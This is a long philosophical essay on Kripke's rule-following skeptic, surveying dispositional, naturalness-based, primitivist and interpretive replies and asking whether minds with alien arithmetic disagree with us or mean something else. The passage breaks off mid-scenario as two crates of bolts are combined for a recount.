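Philosophers who offer a straight solution to Kripke's skeptic think that some fact about Jones, which we could state without mentioning anyone else, makes it true that he means plus by "+" and not quus. The most widely defended candidate is a disposition, which is what a person or thing would do in given conditions, whether or not those conditions arise. A sugar lump, for example, is soluble even if it never touches water.

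### What Jones would have said

Jones's past sums fit both plus and quus, but his dispositions seem to fit only plus. If somebody had asked him for 68 + 57 yesterday, he would have said 125, and that is a fact about him, just as solubility is a fact about sugar. On the simple dispositional account, Jones means addition by "+" because he is disposed to answer questions of the form "x + y = ?" with the sum. Likewise, he means cat by "cat" because he is disposed to apply the word to cats. A lot depends on whether this account works because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two of the most popular kinds of theory about thought and language have the same general form. One kind holds that an expression gets its meaning from its role in a person's reasoning, and the other that it gets its meaning from what causes the person to use it.

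Defenders of this view have to describe Jones's dispositions without using the idea of meaning, or anything that depends on it, such as intention. "Jones is disposed to answer in line with what he means" is true, but it doesn't explain what meaning is.

Kripke first shifts the point at which quus departs from plus. Nobody is disposed to add numbers with a trillion digits. Reading out one such number at a digit a second would take more than 31,000 years, and Jones would die before he had heard the question. So he isn't disposed to give the sum of every pair of numbers. The finitude problem is that skaddition, which departs from addition only on sums too large for anyone to do, fits his dispositions as well as addition does.

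The error problem concerns people who add badly. Suppose that Brown never carries. Asked for 19 + 19, she adds 9 and 9, writes down the 8 and forgets the 1, then adds 1 and 1 and writes 2. She always answers 28. Kripke thinks we would normally say that Brown means addition and has made a mistake. But on the simple account, the answers she would give determine what she means, and those answers are all correct for a different function, addition without carrying. So the simple account can't distinguish someone who makes mistakes in addition from someone who correctly computes another function.

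The simple account also faces the normativity problem, because it describes only what Jones will say, whereas Kripke wanted to know what Jones should say. If Jones is tired and disposed to answer 115, he should still answer 125, given what he means by "+". *Blind Rule-Following* (Boghossian 2012) gives a version of the problem that doesn't depend on any strong notion of obligation. If Jones follows the rule for addition, his accepting that rule explains why he is disposed to say 125, and also gives him a reason to say it. But nothing explains itself or is a reason for itself, so accepting the rule can't be the same as having the disposition.

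A defender of the dispositional view can reply that a general disposition may explain a particular one, as a man's generosity explains why he is likely to tip this waiter. This explains why Jones is disposed to answer 125 but doesn't give his reason for answering that way, since his reason isn't that he tends to answer with sums.

### The glass on Alpha Centauri

Blackburn (1984), in *The Individual Strikes Back*, replied to the finitude problem by comparing Jones with a glass. A brittle glass is disposed to break at endlessly many places and times, and against endlessly many surfaces. It would break if someone banged it on a rock on Alpha Centauri, even if it would decay long before anyone could get it there. So a finite object can have a disposition that covers endlessly many cases. Blackburn suggests that the same is true of Jones. The answer Jones would accept to a huge sum is the one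 he would reach by repeating the procedures he is disposed to use, as often as the sum requires. He has this disposition even though he would die before finishing, just as the glass is brittle even though it would never reach Alpha Centauri.

The skeptic may suggest that Jones's dispositions change when the numbers get very big. Blackburn answers that one could equally call a glass "shmittle" rather than brittle, meaning that it breaks when struck except in some untested situation. This is the old doubt about induction, which applies to every claim about dispositions, so the skeptic can't use it as a special objection to meaning.

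Lawson (2025), in *Kripkenstein's Monster*, sides with Blackburn. She says that Jones only needs to be able to carry out a process that leads to the answer in any new case, so his finite mind doesn't have to store infinitely many answers. School arithmetic shows how little this might require. In each column Jones adds two digits and perhaps a carried 1, so there are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible steps, and he has probably done all of them many times. Repeated column after column, these steps determine the sum of any two numbers, however long.

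Boghossian once found the comparison with the glass compelling, but later decided that it fails. We can see that the glass would break on Alpha Centauri without imagining any change in the glass itself. But no human being could take in a number of unlimited length. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Boghossian called such numbers "inaccessible" in a 2015 paper, and supposed that handling them might take a brain the size of the universe. With a brain like that, Jones would also beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, but this doesn't show that he has the ability to win the world championship.

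The chess comparison seems a little unfair to Blackburn. Beating Carlsen would take abilities that Jones lacks, whereas every step of a trillion-digit sum is one of the 200 he can already do. The skeptic's better objection is that Jones has only ever repeated those steps over a limited number of columns. A procedure with the same 200 steps that stops carrying after the trillionth column fits what he has done just as well. To say that Jones is *using* one and not the other is already to say which rule he follows. Blackburn will say that this is "shmittle" again. But what the glass is made of settles what it would do on Alpha Centauri, while nothing about Jones seems to settle what he would write in a column he could never reach.

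Blackburn's reply still makes the problem much smaller, since it now concerns only sums that nobody could do and not 68 + 57. A defender of dispositions could accept that nothing settles what Jones means for those sums. But then, when Jones says that x + y equals y + x for all numbers, it would be unsettled what he is claiming about most of them. Mathematicians would object, because they believe they have proved this for every number.

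Blackburn thinks Kripke's objection about error overlooks a person's other dispositions. Brown is disposed to answer 28, but she may also be disposed to take it back. If she counted out two heaps of 19 marbles and found 38, she would probably cross out her answer. So Blackburn proposes that someone means by "+" the function that accords with their *extended* dispositions, which cover the answers they would give and keep after investigating, and those they would accept if they repeated their procedures often enough. On this account, Brown means addition. But people also take back right answers when a confident friend tells them they are wrong. Blackburn needs to say which investigations count without saying that they are the ones that lead to the correct answer.

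He also doubts that someone could follow a deviant rule without showing any sign of it until they reach the odd case. Suppose a foreman tells a bricklayer to add bricks to a stack two at a time, and the bricklayer takes this to mean two at a time up to 1000 and four at a time after that. The bricklayer may protest straight away, because he can't carry four bricks. Wittgenstein's pupil, who passed every test up to 1000, might have revealed his misunderstanding earlier if his teacher had talked to him about larger numbers. This is a sensible point about deviant rules whose odd cases people can reach, but it doesn't help with skaddition.

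Blackburn thinks that dispositions can pick out which function Jones means, but he agrees with Kripke that they don't explain what it is for Jones to be faithful to a rule he adopted earlier.

### Warren's normal conditions

The most discussed recent defense of dispositionalism is Jared Warren's *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020). Warren thinks that the finitude problem can be solved if the error problem can, so he concentrates on error. He tries to specify which of Jones's dispositions count by setting three conditions. Berg (2025) examines these one by one in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*.

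Warren calls a situation *normal* if nothing inside or outside Jones is interfering with his general cognitive functioning. For example, he isn't drunk or exhausted, and there is no gas in the room affecting his mind. A disposition is *general* if Jones acts on it in the overwhelming majority of situations of a certain kind, so occasional lapses are allowed. It is *stable* if the proportion of deviating answers approaches zero as his independent attempts at a question increase. On Warren's view, Jones means addition by "+" if he has a general and stable disposition to answer with the sum in normal situations.

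Warren applies this to each step of a sum as well as to its answer. If a man forgets to carry the 1 in the seventeenth step of a long addition, he has made a mistake rather than correctly computed some other function, because he has a general and stable disposition to carry the 1 at that step in normal situations. This explanation doesn't seem to use the notion of meaning, so Warren believes he has explained meaning in other terms.

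Critics reply that the idea of a normal situation already assumes what Warren wants to explain. As the Stanford Encyclopedia puts the objection, Jones might mean some quus-like function and be giving the sum by mistake, even when he is clear-headed. To exclude this, Warren would have to add that in normal situations Jones means addition. The objection seems too quick, because for Warren, meaning addition just is having the disposition, so he will deny that the case is possible.

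Andrea Guardo makes the point better with what he calls the privilege argument. Jones has different dispositions when he is rested and when he is drunk, and we need a reason why the rested ones should fix what he means. Warren can't answer that Jones gets his sums right when he is rested, because this presupposes that we already know which answers are right for him.

He appeals to history instead. Jones would answer differently without oxygen, but we don't say that oxygen interferes with his thinking, because human minds evolved and developed in an atmosphere that contains it. Berg isn't sure how persuasive this is. It does give a reason, independent of arithmetic, to treat some conditions as normal for human beings. But while that supports the claim that Jones's brain works well in those conditions, it doesn't yet show that what he says in them determines what his words mean.

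Berg also objects to the stability condition. Suppose someone repeatedly asks Jones for 68 + 57, and he always says 125. On another possible rule, the right answer is 5 on prime-numbered attempts and 125 on all others. Jones breaks this rule on 25 of the first 100 attempts, but primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and over the first million attempts he breaks it less than 8 percent of the time. The proportion keeps falling towards zero, so his answers are stable for this rule as well as for addition. Warren could demand no exceptions, but he allows them because clear-headed people do make slips.

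Warren admits that his conditions will not rule out every error. Berg thinks this concedes the main point. If Jones's dispositions in normal situations determine what he means, then an answer he is settled on in those situations cannot be mistaken. Brown, sober and well rested, has a general and stable disposition to answer 28, so Warren seems committed to saying that she means addition without carrying.

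Berg adapts another example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose that Jones can't tell elms from beeches and calls both of them "elms". By Warren's conditions, Jones means elm or beech by "elm". But Jones knows that elms and beeches are different trees, and that "elm" names only one of them. One could reply that he is disposed to defer to people who know about trees. Berg answers that the standard then comes from outside Jones, so his own dispositions no longer explain it. Sums are a little easier for Warren, because Brown can check her answer by counting marbles without deferring to anybody.

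### A machine that adds

An adding machine may seem able to succeed where Jones fails, because it doesn't get tired and its wiring embodies a definite procedure. Perhaps Jones means plus because something in his head works like such a machine.

Kripke's response depends on what we mean by the machine. If we mean its program, a list of instructions, someone has to interpret the instructions, and the skeptic can reinterpret them as he did the word "count". If we mean the physical object, it is finite and can break down. A calculator with eight digits can't display the answer to 99,999,999 + 1, and if a wire melts, it may display 7 for 2 + 2. We say it has broken down because we know what its makers built it to do. If we went only by what it does, we would have to say that it perfectly computes a function that gives 7 for 2 and 2.

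Blackburn illustrates this with two physically identical calculators. The makers of one wanted it to add, but a hardware mistake makes it compute a bent function. The makers of the other wanted that bent function. So the first machine is faulty and the second works perfectly, although they would behave identically. The standard of correctness for calculators comes from the people who make and use them. This doesn't help with Jones, because he has no designer whose plans we could look up, and if he had one, the skeptic would ask what the designer meant by "+".

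Jeff Buechner has extended this argument from calculators to physical computers in general. He thinks it threatens the usual definition of a computer as a physical machine that performs computations. If nothing physical settles which function a machine computes, that definition doesn't tell us what any machine is computing.

Boghossian says that people who say a calculator adds can still mean that its programming has given it the rule for addition, and that this explains its answers. They don't mean that the rule is its reason for giving them, since a calculator doesn't act for reasons. He also argues that moving Jones's rule-following into a part of his brain that he isn't aware of wouldn't help. If that part represents the rule, it has to work out what the rule requires in each case, which is itself a case of following a rule. If it doesn't, it is just a mechanism with certain dispositions,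 and the finitude and error problems return.

### Lewis: plus is the more natural thing to mean

The American philosopher David Lewis held that the simplicity of addition, or something close to it, helps to make addition what Jones meant. Kripke's reply about simplicity doesn't count against this view. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis considers what he calls the naive answer to the puzzle, which is that adding is going on in the same way when the numbers get big, whereas quadding is doing something different. Nothing in Jones amounts to an intention to do different things in different cases, so he intends to add. Lewis thinks this answer is correct, but that anyone who gives it has to explain why adding counts as going on in the same way.

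Lewis explains this by holding that some properties are more natural than others. Having a certain electric charge is a perfectly natural property, because things that share it resemble one another. Being grue is much less natural than being green. Adding isn't perfectly natural either, but quadding is, as Lewis puts it, "worse by a disjunction", because its definition needs one rule for some cases and another for the rest. That makes quadding less eligible to be what someone intends. On a common reading of Lewis, the best interpretation of Jones determines what he means, and that interpretation assigns him the most natural meaning that fits his use and his dispositions.

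Lewis's notion of naturalness fills the gap that Blackburn and Warren leave. Jones's dispositions exclude every function that differs from plus on a sum he could do. The remaining rivals differ from plus only on inaccessible numbers, and plus is more natural than any of them. Lewis also needed naturalness for his account of the laws of nature, so he didn't invent it just to solve this problem.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Boghossian objects that he can see no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both properties like charge and mathematical functions. Two electrons resemble each other in their charge, and that resemblance affects how they behave. It is much less clear what would make one function more natural than another in that sense. We can't judge naturalness by the length of a function's definition, because the length depends on which words we start with. Suppose a third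 function gives 5 when both numbers are below 57 and their sum otherwise. Someone who grew up with quus and this third function could say that *plus* is the disjunctive one, since it matches quus when both numbers are below 57 and the third function otherwise. Lewis has to say that this person started with the wrong functions. Most people would agree with him, but it is hard to say what makes them wrong in arithmetic, where there are no physical resemblances to appeal to.

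A different complaint is that Jones knows what he means by "+" without first comparing the naturalness of various functions. This doesn't seem to be a serious difficulty for Lewis. People recognised water long before they knew any chemistry, so a fact can make something what it is even if nobody uses that fact to identify it. Jones's authority is harder for Lewis to explain. We usually take a person's word for what he means, but not for how the world is structured. If what Jones means depends partly on naturalness, which is a feature of the world, it isn't obvious why we should take his word for it.

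### Ginsborg: taking an answer to fit

Lewis's account, which appeals to naturalness, and Blackburn's, which appeals to extended dispositions, both leave out Jones's own attitude to his answers. Hannah Ginsborg, who reads the skeptic's challenge as one about knowing how to go on, makes that attitude central. On her view, someone means something by a word if they are disposed to use it in certain ways and also take those uses to be appropriate.

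A child who has learned to recite 2, 4, 6, 8 might get to 40 and say 42. She may not yet have the idea of adding two, and couldn't state any rule, but 42 seems to her to belong there, given what she has said so far. Ginsborg takes this sense that an answer fits to be primitive. The child's grasp of the rule comes out of it, so she doesn't first have to grasp a rule and see that 42 conforms to it. According to Lawson, Ginsborg finds the same idea in Wittgenstein, whom she reads as relying on a natural human ability to go on in the same way.

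This gives Ginsborg an answer to the normativity problem that the simple account lacks. The man who blurts out the right sum after a blow to the head has the disposition, but he doesn't take his answers to be appropriate to anything, so he doesn't mean addition. Because taking an answer to be appropriate doesn't involve interpreting a rule, the skeptic can't start a regress by reinterpreting "count" as "quount".

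Ginsborg does better than Warren at distinguishing Jones from a machine, but she seems no better at explaining why he means plus rather than another function. She thinks the correct uses of a word are those the speaker is disposed to regard as appropriate. But Jones has no view about the answer to a trillion-digit sum or about which answer would be appropriate, so his sense of what is appropriate is compatible with skaddition. Verheggen and Miller both argue that if Ginsborg falls back on the disposition to fix the function, she inherits the problems of the dispositional account. Brown is also a problem for her account, because 28 strikes Brown as exactly the right thing to say.

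### Facts that consist in nothing more basic

The remaining option is to say that Jones's meaning plus is a basic fact about him, which can't be explained in terms of dispositions, feelings, patterns in his brain or anything else. Kripke considers this option briefly and calls it desperate. He objects that it leaves the state completely mysterious, and that it is hard to see how any finite state of a finite mind could rule out every quus-like interpretation.

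Several philosophers think that Kripke dismissed too quickly the idea that meaning something by a word is an irreducible fact about a mind. Colin McGinn and others object that the skeptic merely assumes that meaning must consist in something else, and Warren Goldfarb thinks that Kripke assumed from the start that the facts had to be physical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, holds that Kripke needed to show that there is something objectionably strange about such irreducible facts, but didn't. Few philosophers deny that people are conscious just because they have had little success explaining consciousness in physical terms.

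Boghossian applies this idea to thoughts, not words. A word is only a mark or a sound, and it means nothing until someone does something with it. A thought about addition doesn't begin as a meaningless mark. Jones has no access to whatever symbols his brain may use, so he can't be following rules for using them. If thoughts have their content without rules, Jones can use them to form an intention, for example to use "+" for addition. The intention is general, so it covers 68 + 57 even though he has never done that sum. Crispin Wright, who had earlier defended the community view, later argued similarly that ordinary intentions have the features that puzzle the skeptic.

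McDowell also refuses to explain meaning in other terms, but he does so because he thinks the skeptic's demand rests on a mistake. Boghossian takes the demand seriously and answers it with basic facts about thought.

He even uses the finitude problem to argue for them. Jones's dispositions, and all the other facts about him that we could state without using the idea of meaning, leave open whether he means plus or skaddition. So if he definitely means plus, his meaning plus must go beyond those facts. One can resist this argument by accepting that it is unsettled what Jones means for inaccessible numbers. But if it is settled, it is hard to see what else could settle it, unless Lewis is right about naturalness.

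One may still wonder how Jones knows which of these basic states he is in. He has authority about what he means, although meaning plus doesn't feel like anything in particular. Wright suggests that, under good conditions, Jones's judgment about what he intends determines what he intends. Boghossian objects that this judgment also needs a content, which something other than Jones's judgment would have to give it.

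Boghossian has become less comfortable with the position. In 2012 he argued that the regress he finds in McDowell's appeal to customs also affects intentions, no matter how many thoughts we treat as basic. If Jones intends to answer every email as soon as it arrives, he still has to infer from this that he should answer the one he has just received. Boghossian concludes that we may have to treat following a rule as basic too, and he isn't sure that we can make sense of doing so. Basic facts about thought still determine which function Jones means, but they don't explain how that meaning guides him when he writes down 125.

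### Visitors and shop tills

Suppose that visitors from another planet do sums, and that their answers have matched ours on every sum both sides have tried. On the view that dispositions fix meaning, the visitors mean what we mean, at least for sums that either side can reach, if they would also give our answers to the sums nobody has tried and would correct the same slips. It doesn't matter whether they learned arithmetic from a teacher or have anything like a human brain. In Warren's version, what counts as a normal situation depends on how a creature's mind evolved and developed. If the visitors' ancestors breathed methane, a room full of oxygen might confuse them, so we would have to know some of their biology before we could tell a slip from a settled answer. A shop till that has matched our answers has no such history, so its owner has to ask the manufacturer what it was supposed to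 do.

Lewis gives the best reason for expecting the visitors to mean plus. Naturalness is the same for everyone, so if their use fits plus and some quus-like function equally well, they mean plus, just as we do. But if Boghossian is right that naturalness doesn't apply to functions, this reason fails. Lewis's argument is also about what a subject intends, so it doesn't apply to the till unless we say that the till intends something.

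On Ginsborg's view, the till means nothing by its "+" key, however reliable it is, because it doesn't take its answers to be appropriate. The visitors do mean something by "+" if their answers seem appropriate to them. But a creature's sense of what is appropriate comes from its nature, and the visitors' nature may differ from ours. If 5 seemed to all of them the appropriate answer to 68 + 57, then 5 would be the correct answer, given what they mean by "+".

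If Boghossian is right that facts about thought are basic, then the visitors' answers are good evidence that they mean plus, but their meaning plus doesn't consist in those answers or in anything we could find by examining their brains. Since Boghossian thinks these facts go beyond all the physical ones, it seems that an atom-for-atom copy of Jones might mean something else by "+", which few people will find easy to believe. William Child thinks we can refuse to explain meaning in other terms without accepting that possibility. In that case the copy would mean plus as well, though we still couldn't explain why by describing its atoms.

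## Whether a mind that adds differently disagrees with us or means something else

Suppose one of these visitors has matched our answers on every sum of two numbers below 57. Jones asks her for 68 + 57. She says 5 and stands by it when he objects. Whether they really disagree about the sum depends on what she means by "+", and at least four descriptions of her fit the story so far.

She may mean plus, as Jones does, and stand by 5 only because she hasn't found the mistake in her working. Or she may mean quus and have worked out the answer correctly. Or she may be following no rule. If Jones asked her again and got 31, then 5, then 800, and she was equally content with each, her "5" would not be an answer at all. Finally, she may mean plus, understand the question just as Jones does, and still believe after checking her working that 68 plus 57 is 5, not 125.

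| Description | What she claims by "68 + 57 = 5" | Is the claim true? | Does she disagree with Jones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has made a mistake | 68 plus 57 is 5 | No | Yes, until she checks |
| She means quus | 68 quus 57 is 5 | Yes | No |
| She follows no rule | Nothing | Neither true nor false | No |
| She means plus and rejects 125 | 68 plus 57 is 5 | No | Yes, even after checking |

If she means quus, Jones has nothing to object to, since he agrees that 68 quus 57 is 5. She can agree that 68 plus 57 is 125 once she has a word for plus. They are like an American and a Briton who argue about which floor is the first floor. Neither is wrong about the building, and the argument ends when one of them notices that the other starts counting from a different floor.

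The German logician Gottlob Frege made a similar point about the moon. He argued that if each of us used the word "moon" for an idea in our own mind, a dispute about the moon's properties would be pointless, because we would not be talking about the same thing. David Cerbone, who discusses this passage in Crary and Read's *The New Wittgenstein* (2000), describes this as the difference between contradicting someone and merely differing from them.

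### Whether anyone can mean plus and deny 125

We and the visitor are in lasting conflict over arithmetic only if she means plus and still denies that 68 + 57 is 125. Some philosophers think nobody could do that. In *Wittgenstein on necessity*, Couldrick (2022) borrows Adrian Moore's distinction between denying a proposition and rejecting it. To deny a proposition is to think in its terms and count it false, whereas to reject it is to decline to think in those terms at all. Couldrick reads Wittgenstein as holding that a truth such as "an aunt must be female" is a rule that partly defines "aunt", so someone who says that her uncle is an aunt is using the word for something else. If sums work the same way, the visitor can reject "68 + 57 = 125" by refusing to use our "+", but she can't deny it.

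This seems right about 2 + 2 = 4, but not about every sum. Couldrick mentions an example from Severin Schroeder that suggests why. It is a rule of chess that a bishop moves diagonally, whereas it only follows from the rules that White can mate in three moves from some particular position. A player can understand chess perfectly well and still deny that there is a mate in three. Similarly, someone can mean plus and sincerely deny the correct total of two forty-digit numbers, perhaps because she trusts a faulty printout more than her own working. The closer a sum is to the steps by which we teach addition, the harder it is to understand somebody who denies it, and 68 + 57 is quite close.

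Timothy Williamson goes further and argues that someone can understand "Every vixen is a vixen" and still dissent from it, for example because she thinks the sentence implies that there are vixens and believes there are none. She counts as a competent speaker because of how she uses the words otherwise. If Williamson is right, the visitor could mean plus and still deny that the answer is 125, as long as she had some intelligible reason and was normal in other respects, though nobody has yet described such a reason.

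### The truth of a sum and the choice of a function

The truth of 68 + 57 = 125 is a separate matter from which function a mind's words express. The skeptic accepts that the sum is true and questions only which function is meant. People who worry that other minds might have a "different arithmetic" often confuse the two. We can easily imagine minds that use "+" for some function other than addition, but it doesn't follow that 68 and 57 have a different sum for those minds.

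If we had all grown up using "+" to mean quus, the sentence "68 + 57 = 5" would have been true. But 68 plus 57 would still have been 125, because only the meaning of "+" would have been different. Javier Kalhat thinks that anyone who treats necessary truths as rules for using words must deny this. He argues that the rules could have been different, so on this view the truths could have been different too, and then they weren't necessary. Couldrick replies that if "bachelor" came to mean "scientist", we could truthfully say "Pedro is a bachelor and he is married", but that wouldn't make anyone who is a bachelor in our present sense married. This is a good reply, and it works equally well for "+".

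The choice of a function isn't arbitrary just because people could have used another. Couldrick imagines two communities that use the word "gold" for a shiny yellow material. One builds temples with it, and the other makes sculptures to bury with the dead as gifts for God. Chemists then tell both that the material comes in two kinds with slightly different atoms. The sculptors care most about shine, so if one kind is shinier, they may decide that only this kind was ever fit to be called gold. The builders may say that gold varies, as people do. Neither community is wrong about the facts, and each has reasons for its concept that come from how it uses the material. Similarly, plus is useful to anyone who collects and stores things and wants to know how many there will be, while quus is useless for that once the heaps get big.

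The distinction assumes there is a fact about which function the visitor's words express. If the skeptic is right that there is none, there is also no fact about whether the visitor and Jones disagree, and the four descriptions are different ways of talking about the same behaviour.

### People who price wood by the ground it covers

In part I of the *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, a posthumous collection of notes, Wittgenstein tries to imagine people whose calculations strike us as completely wrong. He starts with ways of pricing firewood that few readers would find puzzling. A merchant might charge by volume, by weight, or by the woodcutter's age and strength, or let everyone take what they liked for a fixed sum. Wittgenstein then describes merchants who pile their timber in heaps of arbitrary height and charge in proportion to the ground each heap covers. They justify this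 by saying, "Of course, if you buy more timber, you must pay more."

Suppose a heap of wood is 2 metres high and covers 6 square metres, so it contains 12 cubic metres. A visitor who wants to correct the merchants lays the same logs out in a heap 1 metre high, which covers 12 square metres and so costs twice as much. Wittgenstein thinks this might convince them. But they might reply, "Yes, now it's a lot of wood and costs more", and we would have nothing further to show them. In that case, he says, we should presumably conclude that they don't mean what we mean by "a lot of wood", and that they have a quite different system of payment.

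Cerbone retells the story without the English words. The merchants call a heap that covers more ground "plonk wood", and say a heap has become plonk wood when someone spreads it out. Nobody would be tempted to translate "plonk" as "more". If they also asked for "plonk silver" when they wanted more coins, we might guess that "plonk" meant something like "more valuable". On this telling, the merchants seemed mistaken only because Wittgenstein's story gave them our words.

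Crispin Wright thought that Wittgenstein's example of the wood merchants fails. If the merchants want what we want from a measure of wood, such as knowing how much they need for the week, they are very bad at measuring. If they want something else, we have no reason to say that they have a concept of quantity at all. Schroeder (2015), in *Mathematics and Forms of Life*, replies that Wittgenstein would accept this, and that he never says the merchants have a rival concept of quantity. They may admire the skill with which a seller spreads the logs and pay for it, as many of us pay extra for attractive packaging.

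Schroeder's reply makes the story more plausible but less relevant to sums. The merchants multiply areas by prices and get the same totals as we do, but they differ from us in what they choose to charge for. A better example comes from Wittgenstein's lectures, where he imagines people who calculate with rows of strokes and let each group of three share a stroke with the next. Four groups of three then take up 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 9 strokes, so these people say that 4 × 3 is 9. When they have nine sticks to share among three people, they start handing out four to each, and the sticks run out. They may be astonished, but if they are not, Wittgenstein thinks we should say that we cannot understand them.

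### Possible people whom we cannot make sense of

In "Wittgenstein and Logical Necessity" (1965), Barry Stroud uses Wittgenstein's wood merchants to find a position between two others. According to *Understanding Wittgenstein's Wood Sellers*, these are Frege's Platonism, on which the merchants must be insane, and a kind of conventionalism on which there could be ways of counting, inferring and calculating different from ours. Stroud observes that the merchants are easy to understand at first, but become harder to understand the more of their lives we try to fill in.

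Why don't the merchants all buy tall heaps in the morning, spread them over twice the ground and sell them at noon for double the price? When a family lays in wood for the winter, do they expect a heap to burn for longer once they have spread it out? If they do, they are wrong about fires and will get cold. If they don't, then their phrase "a lot of wood" has nothing to do with how much there is to burn, and it is no longer clear why they should pay more for "a lot" of it. Either the merchants are making a familiar mistake, or we lose some of our reasons for thinking that they are talking about amounts.

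Stroud doesn't conclude that such people are impossible. As Patrice Philie explains in *Wittgenstein on Logical Necessity*, Stroud thinks our agreement about what follows from what, which Wittgenstein called agreement in form of life, depends on very general facts about human nature. Those facts could have been different, so there might be a species that reports getting five when it adds two and two. We can conceive that such creatures exist, but we can't grasp the concept they are using, because adding two to two and getting five makes no sense to us.

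Couldrick objects that unintelligible examples can't support anything. If the merchants make no sense when we think them through, then we haven't described a possibility, and the story can't show that our own way of going on might have been different. This objection is serious for anyone who claims to have imagined a rival arithmetic, but less so for someone who claims only that there could be creatures who behave differently, because we can describe each step the stick-sharers would take without knowing what they think they are doing.

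The visitor's case raises a difficulty that the case of Stroud's merchants doesn't. The definition of quus takes two lines and a child could apply it, so we understand quus completely, and the visitor's answer is intelligible on paper. But we find it hard to understand a life in which people use quus in place of addition, so that somebody who has put 68 apples with 57 apples relies on the answer 5 when she decides how many guests to invite.

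Jonathan Lear developed Stroud's position in two papers in the early 1980s. When we reflect on how much our arithmetic depends on what we find natural, he says, we are tempted to conclude that 7 + 5 is 12 only because we are "so minded", and that beings with other minds would have a different sum. But when we try to spell out what they would think, we fail, in the way Stroud describes. Since there is no "for them" to contrast it with, "for us" adds nothing to "7 + 5 is 12", so the "we" disappears and the sum is simply true.

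Bernard Williams read Wittgenstein much as Lear does, and Couldrick criticises both. Suppose "we" includes everyone we could recognise as making sense. There might still be others we couldn't recognise, and we would then have to say that there are alternatives to 7 + 5 = 12 while admitting that we have no idea what they are. Couldrick thinks this is a contradiction. Lear can answer that he never grants such alternatives, because he thinks the idea of being "other minded" has no content. But then it is hard to see what reflecting on human nature has taught us about arithmetic, except that we couldn't do any without a nature of some kind.

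### Interpreting people so that they come out mostly right

Stroud and Lear start from what we can imagine, while the American philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson reach a similar result by asking how we could find out that somebody had a different logic or arithmetic. Quine considers a man who writes "and" wherever we would write "or", and the other way round. We would translate his "and" as our "or" rather than conclude that he had discovered a new law about conjunction, because there is nothing more to meaning "and" than using a word in accordance with the laws of conjunction. Quine also mocks the idea of a people who accept contradictions. If a translator reports that they assent to "p and not p", that is overwhelming evidence that the translator has got one of the small words wrong. As Cerbone quotes him, "pre-logicality is a trait injected by bad translators."

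Davidson gave the general argument for this in the 1970s. An interpreter who meets a stranger knows which sentences the stranger holds true and in what circumstances, but not what the sentences mean or what the stranger believes. She could work out either the meanings or the beliefs from the other, but she starts with neither. Davidson's solution is that she must assume the stranger is mostly right, by her own standards, about the things they can both see, and then adjust. So she can discover that the stranger is wrong about something only if they agree on much else. If his beliefs seemed mostly false, she would have no reason to think she had identified them correctly.

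By Davidson's principle of charity, if the visitor answers 5 only to 68 + 57 and otherwise adds as we do, Jones should say that she means plus and has made one mistake. If she answers 5 whenever one of the numbers is 57 or more, and is never surprised by it, he should say that she means quus, because that interpretation makes everything she says true. He would have to explain away a great many of her answers to say instead that she means plus and rejects the correct answers to all those sums.

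The principle can be too generous, however. It seems to favor reading Brown's "+" as addition without carrying, although most teachers, who know where children usually go wrong, would say that she is adding badly. Richard Grandy's alternative, the principle of humanity, fits her case better. Under this principle, interpreters attribute to a stranger the beliefs they would have had in the stranger's position, including the understandable mistakes. We can imagine forgetting to carry, so we can read Brown as making that mistake. The principle helps much less with the visitor, because we don't know her nature or schooling, and the mistakes she finds natural may not be ones that we could have made.

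Even a perfect method of interpretation would settle what the visitor means only if her meaning is something interpretation can discover. Davidson held that what a fully informed interpreter could learn is all there is to what somebody means. Such an interpreter could in principle miss Boghossian's basic facts about thought, so on his view the visitor might mean plus even if the best interpretation were that she means quus.

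### Whether there are real alternatives

Some readers of Wittgenstein take alternative arithmetics much more seriously. In a 1959 article, the British philosopher Michael Dummett attributed a "full-blooded" conventionalism to Wittgenstein. On this view, nothing in the order "+2" or in our past use of it forces anyone to write 1002 after 1000. Each time we accept a step as necessary, we decide to treat it as a rule, and we could have decided otherwise. Dummett found this very hard to believe, and Philie agrees. If every new step is a free decision that changes what the words mean, and nothing guarantees that you and I decide alike, it would be a miracle that we understand each other. Philie thinks Wittgenstein never held the view, because Wittgenstein says the pupil's training gives the pupil a norm by which his steps can be judged.

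Even if full-blooded conventionalism were true, it wouldn't give us two minds that disagree about a sum. If the decision to write 1004 gives "+2" a new meaning, the pupil who writes 1004 hasn't contradicted his teacher. There could be as many arithmetics as there are people to make decisions, but each would be true on its own terms.

In Schroeder's more moderate version, equations are rules for describing things. A community that had "2 × 2 = 5" in its system of calculation would not believe anything false, though we could call its practice useless and might refuse to call it calculating. He cites Wittgenstein's question whether a coronation is wrong, since a ceremony can look extremely odd to outsiders without being an error. But as Schroeder admits, if people with a rule like "2 + 2 + 2 = 4" put three pairs of nuts on a table and predicted four, their prediction would be false. So they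 can avoid error only by not drawing the conclusions we would draw from the equation, and then it is doubtful that they mean what we mean by it.

David Bloor, a sociologist of science at the University of Edinburgh, looked for alternative forms of mathematics in history. In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), he points out that some Greek mathematicians did not count one as a number, because they thought of it as the source of numbers. He also discusses the proof that no ratio of whole numbers, multiplied by itself, gives 2. Greek mathematicians took it to show that the square root of 2 wasn't a number, while we take it to show that some numbers are irrational. Bloor concludes that what a piece of mathematics means depends partly on the shared assumptions of the people who do it.

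Bloor's examples, unlike the stick-sharers, are real, and they show that people have differed about what numbers are, but not that anyone has got different sums. A Greek who denied that one was a number still had two goats after buying one goat and then another. Bloor could say that the demands of trade and building explain why nobody differed about this, and that mathematicians have differed more where such demands are weaker. But that would explain why people use addition, and it doesn't support the idea that 68 and 57 could add up to anything other than 125.

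### Two crates and a recount

Trading with the visitor should show whether she means something else. Suppose she and Jones trade bolts at one coin each. Both have counted the 68 bolts in one crate and the 57 in another. Jones says there will be 125 bolts when they combine them, and the visitor says "68 + 57 = 5". They empty both crates into a bin and recount.

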